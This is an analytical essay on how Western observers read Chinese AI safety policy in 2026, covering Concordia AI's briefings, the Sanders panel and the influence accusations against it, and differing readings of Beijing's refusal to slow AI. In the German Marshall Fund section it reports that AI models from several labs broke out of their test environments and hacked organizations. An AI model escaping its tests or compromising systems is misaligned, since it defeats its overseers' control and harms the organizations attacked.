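The most likely explanation is that few people know the subject. The compilers wrote that, apart from Concordia's and CSET's work, there were not yet many comprehensive overviews of the key actors. They also told readers who don't know Chinese and have no experience of China not to form strong views from a few English sources. They warned readers about errors in a CSET report and about another publication's close ties to the party-state, but did not warn them that Concordia earns consulting fees from Chinese companies.

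The same online group, the China & Global Priorities Group, had earlier asked China researchers how to study the country well. *We interviewed 15 China-focused researchers*, probably from around 2022, reported their answers. Twelve of the researchers worked at universities and three at think tanks, almost all in Europe, and most came from the interviewers' existing networks. They studied China broadly and did not specialize in AI.

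Many of the analysts warned against treating China as a single actor. By that standard, "China is serious about AI safety" and "China doesn't care about AI safety" are both poor claims, because the listener can't tell whether the speaker means Xi, the CAC, a Tsinghua professor or DeepSeek.

The interviews also help explain why such claims are so common. One researcher said that a speaker who names any Chinese official besides Xi has probably lost the audience. Another said that scholars are rewarded for sounding certain. A third took a different view and argued that academics who keep insisting on nuance give up their chance to influence a debate.

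The researchers disagreed about self-censorship. One said everybody who works with China does it, because people who are too critical lose access. Others thought outsiders exaggerated the problem, and one argued that damaging findings are easier to publish in academic journals. Another had faced the opposite pressure from a book editor who wanted more criticism of China than the researcher thought the facts warranted.

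### Evidence that anyone changed their mind

People often repeat Concordia's findings. In September 2026 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in Jewish World Review, cited the roughly 60% rise in monthly safety papers and Concordia's view that concern in China had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. She concluded that the challenge was no longer to convince China to take the risks seriously. The paper count gives that conclusion little support, because most of the papers are academic.

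Similarly, Concordia's briefings show that people at organizations such as Google DeepMind and CSIS were willing to listen, but not whether they agreed or changed what they did. Some influence would also go uncited. Ng, for example, was on the writing team of the international scientific report on advanced AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio, where she could contribute what she knew without anyone citing Concordia.

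Labenz gives the most detailed account, since he described his views both before and after seeing China. But he had wanted to interview Tse since starting the podcast, had hoped to attend an AI conference in China in summer 2025, and already doubted the American assumptions. Tse did influence him by giving him evidence against those assumptions, but this was a smaller effect than changing a skeptic's mind.

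Others formed their views by visiting China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI. The visitors returned convinced that the United States and China had a common interest. Meetings let visitors ask questions that a translated document can't answer, but on such a short trip this group probably met mostly people already willing to talk to Americans about AI risk.

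Labenz also gave the best evidence that the claim had limited reach. In summer 2026, nearly three years after Concordia's first report, he said that "but China" still ended about half of all AI policy arguments in America. His estimate was only an impression, but it suggests that Concordia and its allies had mostly reached people who were already interested.

An effect on policy is even harder to establish. AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in spring 2026, roughly as Tse had called for nine months earlier. But by then the Treasury was following risks from runaway systems and catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed people in both countries, so American officials had reasons to raise the subject whether or not they had read Tse.

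## The 2026 charges of foreign influence

Colville complained that Western analysts had misread China. In May 2026 an American advocacy group made the much harsher accusation that two Chinese scholars were part of a foreign campaign to slow down American AI. Members of Congress were citing the group's report within weeks. That autumn Concordia AI's leaders toured the United States and talked with AI researchers about slowing down, but nobody seems to have accused them of the same thing.

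### What Zeng Yi and Xue Lan told Sanders

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a livestream of about 75 minutes with four panelists. They were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who both joined online from China. Chinese accounts date the event to 30 April because it was already that morning in China.

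Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen objected to the Chinese guests before the event. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together.

Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* (2026). Zeng agreed that uncontrolled AI development is a serious danger. He said he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because nobody yet knows how to keep it safe. He was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run, and thought a future AI might be "super altruistic" if people first learned to treat other species better.

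Xue said international efforts to manage AI's risks were "fragmented", partly because of geopolitics. He called the story of a race between the United States and China inaccurate, and urged the two countries to find "safe zones" for cooperation, such as safety standards and technical protocols.

Sanders also asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI, which put Xue in the role of interpreter. Xue described quick, narrow rules that officials update as the technology changes, laws on data and privacy, and voluntary commitments by companies. He conceded that the system had "weaknesses and problems". He also mentioned rules to keep online information safe and accurate, but did not mention that regulators check AI models' answers about politics. One reader commented under the transcript that nobody on the panel had discussed political elites using AI to make their rule permanent. That is a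 fair criticism of the whole panel, since none of the Americans asked about it either.

Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, the Institute for AI International Governance, published its own version of Xue's answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It reads more smoothly than Pekingnology's transcript and lacks the phrase "safe zones". It also includes a question about geopolitical rivalry as the "big elephant in the room", which Sanders does not ask in Pekingnology's transcript. The institute may have worked from notes that Xue and Sanders's staff prepared beforehand, so Pekingnology's version is safer to quote.

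### What the Bitcoin Policy Institute documented

Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, attacked the event on 18 May in the institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). He wrote that Zeng and Xue were "not independent academics who happened to be available", and gave two kinds of evidence.

The first was the posts they hold. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance and is a Counsellor of the State Council, an advisory title.

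The second was their record in state media. In 2022 Zeng wrote an op-ed for China Daily that opposed "the building of exclusive groups" and borrowed Xi's slogan about a shared future for mankind. Global Times, a Party tabloid, has run three more of his opinion pieces, and the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed him at length in May 2025. Lyman counted at least six appearances by Xue in China Daily and Global Times in 2024 and 2025. CGTN also interviewed Xue about DeepSeek in February 2025.

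There is no reason to doubt these facts, and an audience should know them. Sanders had told viewers that both men served on the national expert committee and that Xue is a senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, but he left out Xue's State Council title. Lyman included that title but left out the Brookings fellowship.

### What it inferred

From this record, Lyman concluded that the two men had spent years "executing Chinese state media's English-language playbook" on the American debates addressed by a Sanders bill that would impose a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. But an op-ed in China Daily shows only that the editors found the author's views acceptable, and perhaps that the author was willing to use an official slogan, not that anyone told the author what to argue.

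Lyman makes only one specific link between either scholar and an American policy dispute, and it concerns export controls. He wrote that Xue had called US chip controls "counterproductive" on CGTN and had "delivered" the same position two months later from a Senate platform. Most of this is wrong. "Counterproductive" comes from CGTN's own summary of the interview, as Lyman explained earlier in the report. The interview took place fourteen months before the panel, not two. In the transcript, Xue does not mention export controls, and neither Xue nor Zeng mentions data centers.

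Even if Xue had criticized the controls, that would be poor evidence of a campaign. Jeffrey Ding, drawing on his own research, argued the same month that the controls push China to build its own advanced chips.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Lyman called the panel the culmination of the campaign that had produced the moratorium bill, but Sanders had introduced the bill a month earlier. Chinese scientists had also been worrying about AI for years before American towns began fighting over data centers. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The statement against superintelligence that Zeng and Xue backed would also stop Chinese companies as well as American ones.

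A more modest criticism would have been easy to defend. Two people with government posts were unlikely to criticize Beijing in front of a US senator. Xue had also helped to build the system he was describing, and he told Sanders that "we" had organized the companies' updated safety commitments in 2025. Listeners had good reason to treat his account of Chinese regulation as an insider's and to consult other sources about the system's faults, whether or not any campaign existed.

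Other opponents of the event did not rely on Lyman's inference. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, but described Zeng and Xue simply as "two Chinese academics". Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials".

### A report mostly about data centers

Lyman's report covers Zeng and Xue in one subsection, with a few mentions elsewhere. Most of the report is about opposition to data centers in the United States, which Lyman attributed to three foreign sources.

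The Chinese state outlet CGTN blamed data centers for rising American energy prices in an October 2025 video, and China Daily, also state-run, published a similar article the following March. Meanwhile, the Chinese state was paying up to half of the energy costs of data centers in China. This is the most persuasive part of the report because the coverage is public and contrasts with China's domestic policy, but it doesn't show how many Americans the coverage persuaded.

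The next source was a network of left-wing American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The New York Times had investigated the network in 2023 and found that its output closely followed Chinese government positions. The last source was foreign billionaires, mainly the Swiss Hansjörg Wyss and the British Alan Parker, whose foundations support environmental and other advocacy groups. Lyman did not claim to have shown that the three worked together. He left that question to the tax authorities, the intelligence agencies and the enforcers of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign principal, such as a government, to register. He wanted the authorities to examine the Singham network's failure to register, but did not ask them to do the same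 for Zeng or Xue.

The institute has its own interests, and has argued for two years that American leadership in computing infrastructure is essential to national security. Lyman was previously public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, the kind of business a moratorium on data centers could hurt. He was later a senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent, who had objected to the Chinese guests. His biography at the end of the report lists both jobs. These jobs don't make his facts wrong, but readers can reasonably take them into account, since he asked readers to judge Zeng and Xue by their posts and past publications.

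### From the report to Congress

Three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, wrote to the director of the FBI and the two co-chairs of the president's science advisory council. They cited evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns against American AI and wanted a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo. They relied on Lyman's report and one from the right-leaning group Power the Future, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*. When reporters asked Trump whether he was worried that China was funding opposition to data centers, he said he wasn't, adding, "They do things to us, and we do things to them."

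On 10 June Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. His letter, like the Fox News coverage in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026), is also mainly about data centers. Cotton mentioned the Sanders panel in two sentences and repeated Lyman's phrase "Chinese government affiliates" without naming either man. He added a description that was not in Lyman's report, calling one panelist a professor from Tsinghua, "a crown jewel of China's Military-Civil Fusion strategy" that hosts defense laboratories. That professor is Xue, who has spent his career studying science and technology policy, so the work of engineers elsewhere on a large campus is very weak evidence about him.

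Some of Lyman's other claims also grew firmer. He had left open whether the different foreign groups coordinated, but Cotton wrote of reports about a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Lyman also cited a charge sheet in which the Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the ultimate paymaster of Singham's network. But later in the report he described the Indian payments as "judicially identified", and Cotton wrote in his letter that "various investigations have found" that Beijing is the paymaster.

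Six House Republicans sent the Justice Department another request by letter on 21 July (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). They cited Lyman's report and OpenAI's June report on China-linked influence operations in American AI debates. They asked whether groups lobbying on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA, and whether anyone was hiding foreign money behind non-profits. They did not mention the Sanders panel or the two scholars.

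Sanders's next event of this kind was a private briefing for senators in September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of them from China. Sanders may have decided that Chinese guests would distract from the subject, or he may have wanted different speakers for a closed meeting.

### Concordia's American tour

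On 18 November Politico reported that Concordia had briefed American AI laboratories. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, summarized the story for the San Francisco news site SFist. A delegation had visited OpenAI's headquarters in October and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind had joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

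Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said the talks covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns, and whether countries could coordinate to develop more powerful AI more slowly. Ng said American researchers especially wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and scientists took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same.

Maxwell reported the researchers' questions but not Concordia's answers. This omission is serious because the answers would show whether Concordia had exaggerated the chances of a deal. Concordia could have told OpenAI's staff that Beijing had just refused, that Beijing might soften its position, or that nobody knew.

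Concordia AI did not make the tour a headline item in either newsletter it published in October, so many outsiders probably first heard of it from Politico. Concordia had briefed Western organizations before and may have considered the tour routine. Announcing it would still have been wise, given how Washington had treated Zeng and Xue.

### Who has accused whom

Lyman, Cotton and the six House members didn't mention Concordia or any Western analyst of Chinese AI policy, including Ding, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. In the first weeks after Politico's story, nobody in Congress seems to have publicly accused Concordia of working for Beijing, though there may have been a private inquiry or a little-noticed statement.

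In the same article, Maxwell covered several matters that did not involve Concordia, though readers could easily think they did. Maxwell mentioned that two Republican committee leaders, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. That inquiry is about products such as Alibaba's Qwen models, not Concordia's visit. Maxwell also covered an agreement among American allies to secure the AI supply chain against China, a security breach at a coding company and a series of computer outages.

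Colville criticized Sheehan, Singer, Jack Clark and Concordia by name, and others have called CSET too hawkish, but none of these critics accused anyone of serving a foreign government.

An accuser could point to real connections. Xue spoke at the safety forum Concordia hosted in Shanghai in July 2026. But so did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, and Xue's presence there is no better evidence about Concordia than about Bengio. Even if Lyman were right about Xue, a charge against Concordia would need separate evidence.

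### The case for worrying

An engagement skeptic can be uneasy about the briefings without accusing Tse or Ng of anything. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends in practice. But if Chinese security officials asked Concordia's staff in Beijing what they had heard at OpenAI, the staff would find it hard to refuse and might be unable to tell anyone about the request.

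The officials would have reasons to ask. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China's minister of state security had published an essay that September on six major risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Even at a briefing based entirely on public Chinese documents, technical staff might show by their questions which dangers worry them most, or what kind of slowdown they would support. No public evidence shows that Concordia has passed on such information.

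Concordia also depends on the tolerance of Chinese officials. Outsiders can check its written reports for topics this dependence leads it to omit, such as censorship, but they can't check its private conversations. If an OpenAI researcher asks in private how firm Beijing's refusal to slow down is, a tactful answer could be quite different from a frank one, and outsiders couldn't compare the two.

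The most serious worry is that restraint would be one-sided. Employees of American laboratories can press their managers, speak to journalists or resign, and some have done so over safety. Chinese researchers have much less room to publicly oppose a national priority. Talk of slowing down together could therefore have more effect in the United States than in China, even if everyone involved were sincere. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), published in a Washington think tank's newsletter, reports that Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he said that efforts to constrain AI would benefit only China. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development.

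This worry also partly applies to the Sanders panel. The panelists wanted countries to cooperate, but the host's bill would have stopped construction only in the United States.

### What the defenders can answer

One answer is that most of the activity was public. Anyone could watch the Sanders panel and use the transcript to identify Lyman's mistakes about it. Zeng signed his op-eds. Concordia's reports and newsletters are also public, so skeptics can check them for bias. This doesn't rule out hidden direction, but it makes Concordia quite different from an organization that conceals what it argues for.

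The answer works less well for the OpenAI briefing, because reports on a website don't reveal what Concordia told the staff. Concordia, or OpenAI with Concordia's agreement, could publish the slides and a summary of the questions and Concordia's answers. OpenAI can also limit the risk by treating the visitors like any other outsiders and not discussing confidential work. Chinese officials would then learn little from such a meeting that they couldn't get from public sources.

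Americans also gain information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials believed safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were discussing the talks between governments that Trump and Xi had agreed to in May, where American officials can check what they hear against secret intelligence. A laboratory can't do that, but it can test open Chinese models and compare the results with Concordia's claims. Concordia has also published unflattering findings about several Chinese companies. The same talks could reveal American weaknesses to Beijing.

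The defenders can say that asking China about slowing down concedes nothing. Krueger complained at the Sanders panel that the US government had never seriously asked China to help stop dangerous AI development, yet people assumed China would refuse. Tegmark added that a deal would not require trust, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. He was too quick to assume that both would see the danger in time. But they were right that researchers can't find out whether China would reciprocate if asking is treated as suspect.

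Concordia was also poorly placed to trick anyone into slowing down alone. Beijing had publicly rejected American calls for a slowdown in September, before the OpenAI visit. Chinese AI experts rejected the idea again in early December, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). If Tse or Ng had told OpenAI's researchers that China was ready to slow down, the researchers could have learned from the news that this was wrong. A subtler claim, such as that officials were more open to the idea in private than in public, would be much harder to check.

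## Five readings of Beijing's refusal to slow AI in September 2026

Between 10 September and 15 October 2026, Concordia, the newsletter ChinaTalk, two Washington think tanks and the New York Times covered the same few events for Western readers. They disagreed about what Beijing's refusal to slow AI meant, and what Concordia could truthfully have told OpenAI's staff in October depended on the answer.

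### A proposal that neither government wanted

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking leading AI developers to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Lim (2026) noted in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Amodei had also described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

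China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on Monday 14 September with a sharp rebuke of Amodei. The ministry called the idea of a coordinated slowdown "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook", SCSP reported. But Lim presented the rebuke as a response to the whole essay, including the part about authoritarian regimes, so it is hard to tell how much Beijing was rejecting a slowdown rather than Amodei himself.

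President Trump did not want a slowdown either. He called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote before meeting Xi Jinping that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Beijing had turned down some American executives, so nobody learned how it would answer a formal offer from Washington. The headline of Rao's report for Semafor referred to "US calls" to slow development, which readers could easily mistake for calls from the US government.

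The two governments did agree on smaller measures. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said they had discussed an AI dialogue and a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Chan, 2026, *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*). Xi came to the White House four days later. The headline of *‘Under human control’* (Business Times, 2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents".

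The White House seems to have meant AI in general, although the dialogue's name might lead safety researchers to expect superintelligence in their sense. The start date could also confuse newcomers. Concordia's newsletter announced in May that China and the United States "launch AI dialogue", and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced in September that they "begin" one, in the title of Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*.

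### The framework that came out the same day

Also on 14 September, the standards committee TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework. According to Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee released it at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, under the CAC's guidance. Taken alone, the framework would have suggested that Beijing took the danger seriously, contrary to the impression left by the foreign ministry's remarks that day.

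The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and it calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. These concerns are similar to Amodei's. One of the framework's five principles also includes "preventing loss of control" in its title.

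The drafters didn't conclude that anyone should slow down. At the start of the principles, they called promoting AI innovation and development the first priority, and treated preventing risks as the aim of governance within that. The table of contents also suggests that loss of control is a small part of a long document. In the English version, risks inherent in AI systems take up about six pages, risks from how people apply AI about ten, and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents about fourteen. Most of the space therefore goes to problems that companies and regulators have to deal with now.

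Xinhua's notice describes the purpose of the third version as building consensus and improving the ability to handle risks. It does not suggest that this version is more binding than the second.

TC260 released both earlier versions of the framework in September, so its usual schedule is enough to explain why this one appeared ten days before the summit. The date is therefore weak evidence that the framework was a message to Washington. The drafters may still have adjusted the wording for foreign readers, since they supplied a full English translation.

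### Concordia put the regulator first

Concordia covered the month in three Briefs of its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Brief #28, on 10 September, was headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio here means the use of AI to create biological dangers). Brief #29, published the day before the summit, set out to explain what the new framework "tells us before Xi meets Trump". Brief #30, in mid-October, discussed what might come next for the talks.

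Regulators and diplomats lead all three headlines. Companies come next, in the lines below the headlines, which cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's work on reward hacking and a new safety department at ByteDance. Those lines also include experts' draft AI laws. Online opinion and the foreign ministry's rebuke do not appear. "Pacing the Frontier" is one of three topics under the headline of Brief #29, listed between the framework and the talks.

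A subscriber who read only the headlines would therefore have learned about a regulator worried about loss of control, a new safety framework and two governments preparing to talk, but not about Beijing's refusal, which mattered most to anyone hoping for a joint slowdown. Concordia's ordering is easy to defend in a newsletter about safety policy, since a new framework may lead to standards and a spokesman's remark usually leads to nothing. The ordering also suits an organization that takes part in such talks.

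Concordia's AI Safety in China explained Chinese attitudes most clearly in May, after the two governments had agreed to restart talks. It wrote that China's policy community "appears open to dialogue on risks from advanced AI" and quoted the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, who wanted a "race to the top" on safety. It also noted that the official Chinese announcement had given no details of the agenda, while Bessent had described a narrow aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On this account, Chinese officials accept that the risks exist and want to discuss them with Washington. They could still refuse to slow down, because a country can want shared warnings and safety tests without wanting to build less.

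An item in Brief #30 is also the best evidence that the month's quarrel did not stop safety work inside Chinese companies. On 13 October, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reported that ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, planned a department to work on alignment and prepare for the dangers of more autonomous models. The article said, citing the Chinese outlet The Paper, that no other frontier laboratory in China had such a department.

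### ChinaTalk and the hostility to Anthropic

Of the interpreters, ChinaTalk gave the most attention to people who dislike Anthropic. Jordan Schneider runs it mainly for Americans interested in technology and policy. It has no single position on engagement. Its guests have included Amodei, who favours export controls, and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. Sheehan appeared in May with Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, to discuss what safety talks could achieve. But ChinaTalk's writers generally treat the rivalry between the US and China as a fact to be understood, and they are closer to Washington's debates than Jeffrey Ding is in ChinAI.

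ChinaTalk is also close to the organizations it covers. Its issue with Sheehan and Gewirtz ran a notice for jobs at Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funded CSET, and mentioned that CSET had won ChinaTalk's first "think tank of the year" award. A reader in Beijing could fairly object that members of one Washington circle are praising each other, especially as Schneider was a CNAS fellow when he defended the CNAS and CSET reports in 2023. He disclosed the fellowship, which lets readers discount his praise, but ChinaTalk is still close to the people it writes about.

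ChinaTalk also carries American views into China. Schneider did not expect his interview with Amodei to circulate there. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* reports that some accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform, published full translations, including Amodei's views on export controls. ChinaTalk's staff then reported on the Chinese reactions. At least some Chinese readers had therefore read Amodei's case against Beijing in full translation well before his essay on pacing.

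*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a ChinaTalk essay published on 18 September, describes how that case was received in China. It starts with a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, had written five days earlier. Liu did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison abhorrent, but thought Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. Three prominent Chinese outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported it, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist".

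Zhang's explanation is that Chinese engineers used to think they shared business sense and utopian hopes with their American counterparts, and have now found that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War. Political analysts in Beijing read the same American blogs and papers as people in Washington, but mistakenly look for a coordinated plot against China, and so miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how much they quarrel with one another. A well-travelled Chinese acquaintance found Amodei's reasoning almost too simple to believe when Zhang explained it to him at a conference in Seoul. Zhang anticipated the complaint that she was treating Americans as ideologues and Chinese as pragmatists, and denied doing either.

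Her evidence shows real anger but not how common it is. People who comment under a popular post mostly agree with it, and China's censors make some opinions safer to express than others. Liu broke off a sentence about communism because he worried about the censors. An engineer who praised Anthropic's proposal that week would have been contradicting the foreign ministry, while attacking Anthropic carried no such risk. The more candid evidence comes from a single conversation Zhang had in Seoul.

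Besides making the Hitler comparison, Liu wrote in his post that he expected AI to match his own work within a year and was sad about it. He said he kept going because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". A joint slowdown is supposed to solve exactly this problem. Liu distrusted Anthropic, but he also wished the race did not exist, so a proposal from someone he trusted might have appealed to him.

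Zhang wanted Americans to understand this hostility, because the Chinese engineers who knew the American AI community best were concluding that it was driven by anti-Chinese ideology. Ding had attacked Anthropic in May on different grounds, mainly its evidence about how fast AI spreads.

### Control and speed

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, works to keep the United States ahead in technology. Of the five readings, its newsletter of 29 September, by Channing Lee, gives the fullest account of Chinese institutions.

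Lee noted that an American president had sided with Beijing against restraint while both governments agreed to manage AI risks together. This seems paradoxical, Lee argued, only if readers assume that the two countries are having the same debate. Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China the main tension is between control and speed. The Party wants companies and local governments to adopt AI quickly, but worries that AI will weaken its hold on information, data and social order.

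The best evidence for this was the essay on six AI risks that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. Chen started with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, none of which requires slower development.

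SCSP then matched these priorities to ministries. The security ministry and the CAC mostly favour control, while the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry favour speed. The government's "AI+" programme aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Lee admitted that the ministries don't divide neatly, since the industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content and the CAC supervises the committee behind the safety framework.

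Scholars and companies carry less weight in the argument. Lee described a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, and judged that it "appears to wield far less institutional authority" than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Companies do real safety work, but political content is a more immediate danger to their business than a future model's abilities. The Chinese military appears briefly, as an institution whose public doctrine shows little interest in restraint, and online opinion does not appear.

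This explanation is strong because it accounts for both the refusal and the framework, but almost any Chinese statement about safety can be made to fit it. When Xi said AI must stay under "human control", Lee asked, "whose control?" That is a good question, but it applies equally well to a sincere statement. The framework's preface is harder to fit to this explanation, because the drafters were worried there about AI outrunning humans in general, and a Party official would lose control along with everyone else.

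Lee did mention that the CAC's "latest governance framework" recognizes loss of control and biological risks. The link goes to a Chinese news item dated 1 September, two weeks before the third version came out, so Lee may have been citing an earlier CAC text, perhaps the one in the headline of Concordia's Brief #28. If so, the link does not show how SCSP would reconcile its argument with the passage on recursive self-improvement.

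### An off switch and a small opening

Most general readers probably got their explanation from a newspaper. Lily Kuo's New York Times report, reprinted in Singapore as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), opens with the Silicon Valley nightmare of an AI that nobody can stop from starting a drone war or setting off a nuclear bomb. Kuo wrote that the response in Beijing could be simple, with the authorities pulling the plug, imposing an internet blackout and rounding up whoever was responsible.

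On this reading, the skepticism comes from confidence in the state. Nathan Labenz found in July that Chinese officials seemed to believe they could suppress a dangerous open model at home, which lends the reading some support. But Kuo's opening does not attribute the idea to any official or scholar, and it would be harder to carry out than to describe. A blackout might protect Chinese networks from a rogue AI running abroad, but it would not switch the AI off. The article is news reporting, so it explains an attitude without recommending policy.

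Above Kuo's text, The Straits Times' reprint added a summary labelled as AI-generated, which includes the claim that "Chinese culture sees AI as a part of nature, not a destructive force". The claim attributes a single view of AI to a culture of 1.4 billion people, and a hurried reader might credit it to the New York Times. Two weeks earlier, the same newspaper had run *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which opened by reporting that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers warned about.

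Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank on US-European relations, was less interested in why Beijing had refused. Writing the day before the summit, Welch attributed the refusal to the two governments' different priorities, politics and business models, and said expectations should be low. Welch's case for talking anyway began with what AI systems had done that summer. In July, a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organizations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also gone beyond what their testers intended.

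Welch therefore relied mainly on incident reports and on the public positions of American executives and Trump. The policy recommendation follows fairly directly from this evidence. Models from both countries have already escaped their tests, so the two governments should build channels now that they will need when the risks are harder to ignore. This argument does not depend on what Chinese officials privately believe, since even a government that cares only about its political security wants to know if a foreign model is loose in its networks. But governments also conceal embarrassing accidents, and a channel is useful only if someone is willing to report them.

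### Emphasis and contradiction

Several of the differences are only in emphasis. Concordia and SCSP both reported that the CAC had recognized loss of control and biological risks. Concordia put this in a headline, while Lee gave it half a sentence before adding that the people most concerned with such risks have little power. Neither misstated anything, but someone who read only Concordia would probably overestimate how much influence the CAC's concern has, and reading only SCSP might lead someone to forget about that concern.

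Kuo's opening and the framework are harder to reconcile. If Beijing were confident that it could always shut AI down, a committee under the CAC would have little reason to write that AI's development might go beyond human control. The framework is better evidence of what regulators will publicly endorse. The skeptical view may be more common among other officials and the public. The same official could also hold both views, trusting the state to deal with today's chatbots while worrying about systems that improve themselves. Either way, neither view can be attributed to China as a whole.

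SCSP and Zhang disagree about causes, and this disagreement matters most for policy. Lee argues that Beijing refused because of what the Party wants at home, so a much friendlier essay from Amodei would have received the same answer. Zhang attributes the hostility of Chinese technologists largely to how Americans like Amodei talk about China, in which case a different tone or messenger might have changed it.

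Lee's explanation of the government's refusal is more convincing. The adoption targets were in place before Amodei wrote, and Chen's remedies would make sense for the Party whatever Anthropic thought of it. Zhang wrote mostly about engineers, and her explanation fits them better, because Liu and his readers name Anthropic and say why they distrust it. Their anger could still affect policy later. A slowdown treaty would need engineers in both countries to report violations and believe the other side was complying, which would be hard to get from people who think safety is an excuse for holding China back.

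Lim drew on both readings in an October article for The Straits Times, suggesting that Beijing was ready to address AI risks but wanted an equal say in setting standards, while Amodei's essay cast it as the authoritarian opponent. That would explain why the Chinese government rejected Amodei's proposal and published its own framework on the same day. Nobody can confirm this explanation until Washington makes an offer that treats China as an equal party.

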